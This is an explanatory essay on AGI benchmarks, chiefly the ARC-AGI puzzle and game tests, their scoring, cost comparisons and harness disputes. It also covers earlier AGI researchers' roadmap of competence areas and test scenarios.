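The 2019 paper discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk in a separate section and leaves all four out of the formula. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, point out that resources matter because, without a limit on them, even a brute-force search with no intelligence could solve any task. When ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-2, it removed the kinds of puzzle that such a search could solve.

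ARC Prize began to publish the cost of a result beside the score. In December 2024 Chollet announced two results for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, which Willison (2024) reproduces. The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize now plots cost per task against score on its *Leaderboard* and treats the relationship as a key measure of efficiency.

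The amount of computation used per task depends heavily on settings. According to Chollet and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. Both saw the same examples, so the extra reasoning would make no difference under Chollet's formula.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde, a developer who builds small puzzle-solving networks, objects that the leaderboard counts computation during the test but not pretraining. With enough pretraining, a company can make almost any test familiar to its model in advance. The objection is good if the chart is meant to compare learning ability, but leaving out pretraining is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what the next answer will cost.

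The same difficulty arises in counting human costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Participants attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Most of that pays for a person's time and willingness to take part. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game.

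The two human cost figures, wages and brain energy, differ by a factor of about 19,000. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid people for about 1,470 attempts or supplied the brain energy for about 28 million. ARC Prize considers energy the closer comparison with AI, but the price of a model run also covers chips, buildings and staff, so wages are the better match for it. Brain energy should be compared with the electricity the chips use. Neither human figure includes the cost of raising and educating the participant.

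### Solvers that start from almost nothing

Some developers avoid the question of how to count pretraining by not pretraining their systems. They usually test on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts.

The meaning of a score depends on which puzzles it comes from. The answers to the public ones are on the internet, and developers can adjust a design until it does well on them. ARC Prize also keeps two hidden sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each. The semi-private set might have leaked because it has passed through the servers of commercial AI companies, which the private set has not. Despite its name, the "public leaderboard" of the annual contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, shows scores on the semi-private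 puzzles.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and uses no training data. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and spends about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card searching for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. Its answer is the grid that this description produces. This is close to searching for the simplest program that fits, which earns no credit under Chollet's formula. But CompressARC also has built-in priors, because its design treats rotated or recolored versions of a puzzle alike.

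The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, revises the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It trains on public puzzles before the test. mvakde calls the 7 million figure misleading because training also adjusts more than 100 million numbers that represent individual puzzles, which mvakde says makes the model more like a lookup table.

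The Tiny Recursive Model's scores depend on how long it trains and on what data. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* describes a version that reached about 15% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from about 8%, after twice as much training with an additional set of puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* estimates that a contest entry has time for only about 15,000 training steps of 384 examples each, 1% of the usual number of examples. The paper therefore trains the network in advance and only adjusts it during the contest. With this method, a model that had scored 10% on public tasks scored 6.67% on the hidden ones.

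mvakde's own network is an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, with eight layers. It trains from scratch in an hour and a half, and the 67 cents covers both the training and the test. An earlier version with 28 million parameters, which mvakde, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, describes, scored 27.5% for $2.

The most informative experiments remove parts of the newer network or its training. When it is trained on each puzzle separately, its score drops from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of its score depends on practice with other puzzles. The score drops to 24% without the component that encodes a cell's position in the grid, which is a small piece of built-in geometry, and also to 24% without the numbers that represent each puzzle. These experiments come about as close as any to measuring priors and experience separately in a working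 system, although the losses overlap and can't be added together.

A network with 50 million parameters from *arc tiny transformer models*, a published set, solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks when its developers simply asked it for answers. It solved 47.75% when it could also train on the test puzzles' own examples and generate 128 candidate answers.

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, has no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, to find programs that describe the grids compactly. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035, compared with about $0.20 for NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest. Case and Danger scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard by combining the two systems.

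| System | Learned from before the test | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Nothing | 76,000 parameters | 20%, public | 4%, public |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Public puzzles | 7 million, plus puzzle entries | 45%, public | 8%, public |
| mvakde's transformer | Public puzzles | Eight layers | 44%, public | 7%, public |
| AlexNot | Nothing, but its authors supplied pattern-matchers | No network | – | 13.33%, public |
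| Model reported in December 2026 | Trained from scratch | 76 million parameters | – | 35.69%, hidden |

The last row comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. It is the most impressive because the score is on hidden puzzles and beats NVARC's 24.03% on the private set a year earlier. A model trained "from scratch" does not use a pretrained language model, but it can still be trained on a huge number of artificial puzzles, which NVARC used heavily. mvakde would ban artificial puzzles from these tests and also dislikes designs with built-in knowledge. AlexNot's pattern-matchers are a kind of cheating by that standard, but legitimate by Chollet's, provided that they count as priors.

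### What the strongest models already know

Nobody outside the companies that make commercial language models knows exactly what the models trained on. Chollet and colleagues argue that what a model can reason about depends on what its training covered. In their view, AI systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the subject well and there was a way to check the answers. They cite that year's gains on ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a programming contest, all in areas that meet both conditions. They write that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way.

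They also found signs that Gemini 3 Deep Think was trained on ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize tests a language model, it sends each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses. A model not trained on the puzzles would have no reason to mention colors, and one guessing from the ten colors would get both right about once in 90 tries.

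This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but weak evidence of anything improper. The training puzzles are public so that people can use them, and OpenAI openly trained o3 on them. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. They worry that hidden puzzles protect a test only against memorized answers. A model that has practiced enough on the public puzzles and can adapt a little will also solve hidden ones that are very similar.

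mvakde goes further and thinks that models learn to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason. The evidence is that scores collapsed when ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1, and that models without later training in reasoning stayed below 10% on the new test. This is suggestive, but ARC Prize had made the new puzzles harder on purpose, often by combining two or more rules. Someone with a real but modest reasoning ability would also do worse on them.

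The claim about human reasoning is the weakest part of the argument, because people also reason better about what they know. A mechanic, for example, reasons better about a broken engine than a novice does. Training coverage may explain the successes of 2025 without setting a firm limit on what such models can learn. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at learning unfamiliar games, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels.

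### Efficiency in data, in actions and in compute

ARC Prize's standard for AGI is learning as efficiently as a human, which can mean several things. Data efficiency depends on how much outside information a system needs, including its pretraining. Action efficiency depends on how many moves it makes in a new environment before it succeeds. Compute efficiency depends on how much calculation it does, and therefore how much money and energy it uses.

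A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. CompressARC needs no outside data but spends 20 minutes on a puzzle that most people finish in two or three. Astra beats people on actions, but only after pretraining on more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

A system can also use more of one resource to reduce its need for another. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while it played. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra built a route finder and a model of the patrols, and checked the model's predictions against what happened on screen. A player with a good model can test plans in it instead of in the game, and those tests do not count as actions. People do this in their heads, although the participants in ARC Prize's study had no code or notepad to help them.

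Action counts are thus closest to the experience term in Chollet's formula, provided that counting starts when the game does. They are also easy to record in the same way for a person and a machine, unlike pretraining. But they don't measure whether Astra uses compute as efficiently as a human. The money spent on Astra's best run would have paid for 1,470 human attempts, more than enough to cover the whole test, since ARC Prize planned to build only hundreds of games. A fall in chip prices could reverse this cost comparison without any change in the model, and profit-based definitions of AGI have the same weakness.

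## What have the ARC-AGI tests shown?

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to put Chollet's definition into practice. The three versions came out in 2019, March 2025 and March 2026. All three use tasks that require only core knowledge, that ordinary people can do without training, and that differ enough from one another to make memorized answers nearly useless.

### Grid puzzles

Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI consist of colored-grid puzzles with a hidden rule. In one public puzzle from version 1, the "before" grid has green lines on a black background, and in the "after" grid every black area fully enclosed by green is yellow. Someone who notices this rule can apply it to a new grid. A version 1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average.

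Version 2 puzzles take about 300 seconds because they combine several steps. A puzzle in this style might have a key along its top edge, showing a red shape with one hole and a blue shape with two, and gray shapes below. The solver has to realize that the top edge is a key, count the holes in each gray shape and recolor it to match. Each step is easy, but the solver has to discover all of them from the same few examples.

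### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains the controls or the goal. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the game s5i5, for example, the player can lengthen, shorten or rotate colored parts on the screen by clicking certain cells. A new player does not know which cells are controls or which arrangement wins. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and kept notes such as "14+=(59,11)", meaning that clicking the cell at (59,11) lengthens the part with color 14.

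Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine everything the player has learned so far. ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games, then screened them. Random play should beat any level after the first less than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize also used program length to check for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The finished test has 135 games, of which 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The public games are deliberately easier.

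### Scoring by actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs on first meeting a game. For each level *l*, the tester divides the human baseline, *h*, by the number of actions the AI used, *a*, and squares the result:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An AI that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Without the squaring, an AI half as efficient as a person would get half the credit. The limit of 1.15 restricts how much a model can gain from a trick, such as one that finishes a 20-action level in two actions. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum credit for a level as 115%, but the formula as printed gives 1.15², or 132%.) An unfinished level earns no credit.

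Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the AI completes *k* of them, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction is the weighted share of levels completed. It stops an AI from making up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others. The second fraction is the weighted average of the level scores. The total score is the average over all games.

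Take an imaginary game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Credit | Weight × credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 5.50 |

The AI finished four of the five levels, but its score is 5.5/15, or 37%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can reason for any length of time between moves. The tester stops it once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This saves money and has little effect on its score, since a level finished at that pace would earn only 4%.

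### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the version 3 games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them independently finished every level on their first encounter with it. Many games had six or more successes, but a game that eight of the ten people failed to finish could still count as one that humans can solve. The 100% figure therefore does not mean that any one person solved all the games, or that a typical person would. The claim for version 2 rests on a similar rule, since Chollet and colleagues required at least two untrained people to have solved each puzzle.

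The 100% figure is partly a result of how the games were selected. In testing, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, about three times as many as the finished test contains. When too few people could finish a game, ARC Prize sent it back to its developer.

The human baseline also leaves out failures, because it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If only three out of ten people complete a late level, the second-best of those three sets the baseline. Matching the baseline on every level would earn 100%, but few people do this. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

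OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but the scoring rule makes an average well below 100% unavoidable. People who give up earn nothing for the remaining levels, and about half of those who finish use more actions than the median. Motivation also affects the average, since many people probably quit before reaching the limit of their ability. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, although testers could play for 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. The baseline is best understood as the performance of a fairly capable person who stuck with the game.

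### The scores so far

Before o3, OpenAI's GPT language models scored between 0% and 5% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network continues training on each test puzzle's examples.

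The o3 scores of 75.7% and 87.5% followed in December of that year. They were the first clear sign that a language model could handle unfamiliar puzzles if it reasoned at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without such reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the reasoning and not just from larger models or more training text.

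Scores fell back to below 10% on version 2. In June 2025 the best model on ARC Prize's list was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with 8.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5%, and xAI's Grok 3 scored zero. That year's contest winner, NVARC, reached 24% on the private puzzles. In December the company Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles for less than $8 per puzzle (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). Poetiq wrote its own prompts and code around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did not train a new model. ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own attempt at an answer.

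Scores fell again when version 3 launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in an early preview in 2025. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored widely.

The next models released did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several failures, one of which is that a model could beat a level without learning the game. It didn't use the win as evidence about which of its actions had been right.

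Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, a little over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter that preserves its reasoning. By late November, several models were close to the maximum on all three versions. The first three columns below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, whose version 3 figures match the adapter scores. The last column comes from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize announced on December 4.

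| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, adapter | Version 3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

All three models have the same score on version 1, so it no longer distinguishes between them, and version 2 is close to that point. Results from smaller models show that version 3 tests a different ability. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A model can be good at working out a rule from examples it is given and bad at finding the rule by trying things. The harness may account for some of the gap, but hardly for all of it.

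The December announcement also covered the annual contest, whose entries run offline and are open source. Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, nearly four times NVARC's score the year before. Three other teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, which nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. The company Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed.

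These results are striking for systems that cannot use a commercial model over the internet. They are weaker evidence of general ability than the commercial scores, because the contestants built their systems for these particular tests. ARC Prize's policy is to discount gains from such tailoring as far as possible on its official leaderboard.

### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize describes efficiency as almost binary. Brute-force methods still waste moves, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

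This finding rules out the explanation that Astra won by trying everything, but the games may still have been less novel to Astra than to people. ARC Prize tried to make them unlike existing games, but a model trained on text about thousands of games and programs has probably encountered most of the new games' individual mechanics in some form. Many people have too, and nobody has measured how much this familiarity helps Astra or people.

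### The harness dispute

In its April paper, ARC Prize said its official scores would not use a harness, because a future AGI should not need outside help designed for a particular task. Every model got the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game and should try to win. Some software still has to pass the screens to the model and decide what it sees of its own past, and those decisions mattered a great deal.

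After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI investigated why. Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its failure at simple 2D puzzles was surprising. OpenAI found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the record, which is room for about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each, while some games last hundreds of moves.

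OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available from one move to the next. Compaction summarizes a record that has grown too long, whereas the old harness cut off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Both settings are ordinary features of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

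Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much higher score from the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, though this is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even so, Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games with three different harnesses.

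ARC Prize has a good argument against counting results from a harness like that one. The harness's designers have told the model how to approach the games, and the test is partly meant to measure whether a model can work that out itself. A strategy that people write after studying the public games may also fail on others. ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

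The argument is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, and ARC Prize did not impose that on its human testers. In April it had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as outside software around GPT-3 and later became part of o1.

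When Astra came out, ARC Prize ran it both ways and published the whole table. Part of it is below, with the costs rounded.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
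| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort barely affects the score. Astra scores higher with no extra reasoning and a memory that works than with maximum reasoning and a poor memory. The adapter is also cheaper, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved.

ARC Prize decided to report both numbers from then on because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. In The Decoder's coverage of the July dispute, Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but accepted this if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

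Identical conditions are not necessarily neutral, however. Moving from the adapter to the standard harness lowers the score of Claude Fable 5.2 by about 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon by 48, and it changes which model comes first. Models trained to rely on private reasoning lose more when the harness discards it. The adapter score is the fairer measure of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model manages with only the notes it writes down.

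Scores from the adapter and the standard harness can't be meaningfully compared, but many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own earlier coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

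OpenAI added to the confusion by revising the scores in its launch post. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, which is how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher figure used a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some revisions favored competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

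The ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. In ARC Prize's table, Astra's adapter score is 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had probably switched to the best run. The post included a disclaimer that its scores were the highest at any effort level. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the changes were corrections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that rerunning tests is quick and good for marketing. The changes are a reason to distrust small differences in company announcements, but they hardly affect the ARC results, since ARC Prize ran those tests itself.

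### Do the results show AGI?

TNW describes the 99.9% score as the basis for OpenAI's claim of an AGI era, which Greg Brockman voiced. ARC Prize disagreed, writing that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". At the launch of version 3, before any model had done well, the foundation said that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

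Its reasoning starts from the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Its standard for AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, so a machine falls short if it can't learn even one simple skill that people pick up easily. Success on that skill closes one gap but is little evidence about the others. By this logic, a low score on ARC-AGI is strong evidence against AGI, while a high score is only weak evidence for it.

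The harness results weaken the first half of this argument. Sol scored 7.8% in large part because it was losing its memory, so the score is weak evidence that it cannot learn simple games. A low score counts against a system only if the tester gave it a reasonable chance to succeed. The scores below 1% in March came from the same kind of setup and call for the same caution, although nobody knows how much better those models would have done with the two settings.

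ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format". Its games follow fixed rules, involve no chance, and each have a definite way to win. Learning to nurse a patient or run a building site is different because other people react unpredictably, feedback may take months, and there is no clear signal that the task is complete. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn small, rule-bound systems from scratch, which is a part of general intelligence that models clearly lacked in the spring.

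Results on other tests suggest that the gain did not carry over to everything. TNW reports that Astra got 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score. Sol got the same score, despite Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score above 93% on all three versions of ARC-AGI with the adapter. A new employee gets months to learn the job, and under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI would also be able to learn it, given the same chance.

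A more difficult objection is that ARC Prize replaces each version with a harder one as soon as AI solves it, so no result could ever count as success. Version 1 lasted five years before o3. AI systems reached 75% on version 2's public puzzles in about nine months, and 99.9% on version 3 in less than six. The Decoder's headline about version 2 described it as a casualty of optimization, which suggests that the short lifetimes may reflect companies targeting a test once it becomes famous, so that scores rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

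*ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". Replacing a test is reasonable if the aim is to find what AI still can't do. It becomes a problem when people treat passing the current version as reaching AGI, which ARC Prize's slogan of a "North Star towards AGI" rather encourages. The series needs a rule for stopping, and Chollet offered one in the o3 announcement. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

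That rule is sensible but hard to apply. A failure to find such tasks might mean that none exist or that the designers have run out of ideas. The designers have also searched only among puzzles and games on a grid, and nobody has tried anything similar with physical skills or jobs that take months to learn.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit the rule at all. ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, and according to Faisal it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The foundation thinks AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. It cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It thinks these proofs used the same abilities that the version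 3 games require, such as exploring, planning and finding a goal.

Few people ever produce a new idea of that kind. If ARC-AGI-4 requires only small inventions that a member of the public could make in 20 minutes, it can keep the human baseline, and the residual gap can still show that machines lack something ordinary people have. If it requires more than that, a low score will no longer show this.

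## Which abilities did early AGI researchers say a human-level system needs?

The idea of testing machines on unfamiliar video games predates ARC-AGI-3. A group of AGI researchers proposed it as one of several scenarios for judging progress, after a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written within days of the workshop, says Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organized it to find milestones and metrics for the field. The researchers belonged to a small movement whose interest in general-purpose machines was not widely shared in mainstream AI, so they started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

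In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, published in *AI Magazine*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) discussed universal intelligence but argued that even an agreed formula would not explain the "human-level" part of the goal. Human intelligence is very flexible, but it is biased toward the kinds of environment in which people grow up. Adams and colleagues called describing those environments formally "largely an unsolved problem" and wrote lists instead.

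Some early AGI researchers took their goal from Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, who wanted a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. This definition is based on work, but it depends on what the system can learn, not on whether firms find it profitable.

Adams and colleagues also adapted requirements from Laird and Wray. One is that no one should have to reprogram the system for a new task. This ruled out the most famous AI systems of the day. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but moving it to a call center would have taken substantial reprogramming. They compared this to operating on a person's brain for each new kind of task.

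### Fourteen areas of competence

| Area | Some of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste |
| Actuation | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
| Memory | Working memory, memory of events, facts and procedures |
| Learning | By imitation, reward, conversation, books and experiment |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, physical and causal reasoning |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, physical, social |
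| Attention | Visual, auditory, social |
| Motivation | Setting subgoals, putting off rewards, altruism |
| Emotion | Perceiving, expressing, understanding and controlling it |
| Modeling self and others | Self-awareness, working out what others believe |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition, appropriate behavior |
| Communication | Speech, gesture, pictures, music |
| Quantitative skills | Counting, simple arithmetic, measuring |
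| Building and creation | Constructing objects, forming new concepts |

Adams and colleagues presented this list as based on intuition, since cognitive science had no complete one. They meant it to keep testers from choosing only tasks that suited the environment they had. A laboratory with a simulated maze might test navigation and planning and never notice that its system could not hold a conversation.

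The list is broader than the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues later took from psychometrics, because it includes emotion, motivation and physical action. But it doesn't separate the abilities that intelligence requires from those that humans happen to have, such as smell, which people can lose without becoming less intelligent.

### From preschool to a stranger's kitchen

Adams and colleagues placed their scenarios on a map of child development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from infants who learn to reach and grasp to adolescents who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn from other people and from tools such as books. The paper mentions seven scenarios but describes six. The seventh may be Nilsson's employment standard, which is the end point of the map.

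In the video-game scenario, the system sees and hears each game and uses the same controls for all of them, but it cannot look at the code. It receives the game's score as something like pleasure or pain. Its developers do not know some of the games. The games might start with something simpler than *Pong* and progress to three-dimensional shooters such as *Half-Life*. Testers would record how long the system takes to learn each game and how well it plays.

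The preschool scenario puts a robot, or a character in a virtual world, among blocks, balls and people to talk to. One task tests whether the system learns to build a pyramid of blocks faster when someone adds verbal explanation to imitation and rewards. Another task uses a story in which Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

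In the reading comprehension scenario, the system works through the grade-school curriculum and takes the usual assessments. It starts with picture books, where the drawings tell much of the story, and eventually has to evaluate texts critically, for instance by spotting misinformation or judging the author's purpose. In a related scenario, it watches a film or cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a sequence of scenes.

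The school scenario puts a virtual student, shown on a large screen, in a real high school class. Hidden assistants may handle speech recognition and vision for it if necessary. It has to learn from the textbook, and testers also survey its classmates about its social behavior and check whether its presence helps or hurts their learning.

The last scenario is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces it to a 2007 interview in which he predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help, and it must cope if it knocks on the wrong door. Adams and colleagues estimated that a 10-year-old could do this in the vast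 majority of homes after a week of practice.

### Why they did not want a single test

AGI researchers disagreed about which tasks should come first in a contest. Those who built robots that develop like children wanted to begin with seeing and moving, while those who worked with logic preferred to begin with language and inference. Any official order would have favored one camp, so the roadmap doesn't set one. Its main purpose was to get rival groups working on the same tasks so that they could compare results.

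A long list of tasks is a flawed test because someone can write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch that picks the right one. Adams and colleagues wanted to make this harder by testing broad families of tasks in settings the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook.

They also proposed a rough scale for partial success. A system that does well, in several scenarios, on tasks from a quarter of the 14 areas (about four) has made interesting progress. At half (seven), the progress is very substantial, and at 90% (about thirteen), the developers could reasonably say they were almost there.

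The scale depends on what counts as covering an area. The full list divides perception into seven parts, and judges might disagree about whether to credit a system with the area if it can see and hear but not smell, taste or touch. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly easy to say what would show full human-level ability, such as a robot that graduates from university, but found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic".

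### Wang: coping without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who has edited a book on AGI with Goertzel, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He objects to defining it by the problems a system can solve. A system that fits his definition has a fixed speed and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment and on any subject, and late answers lose value.

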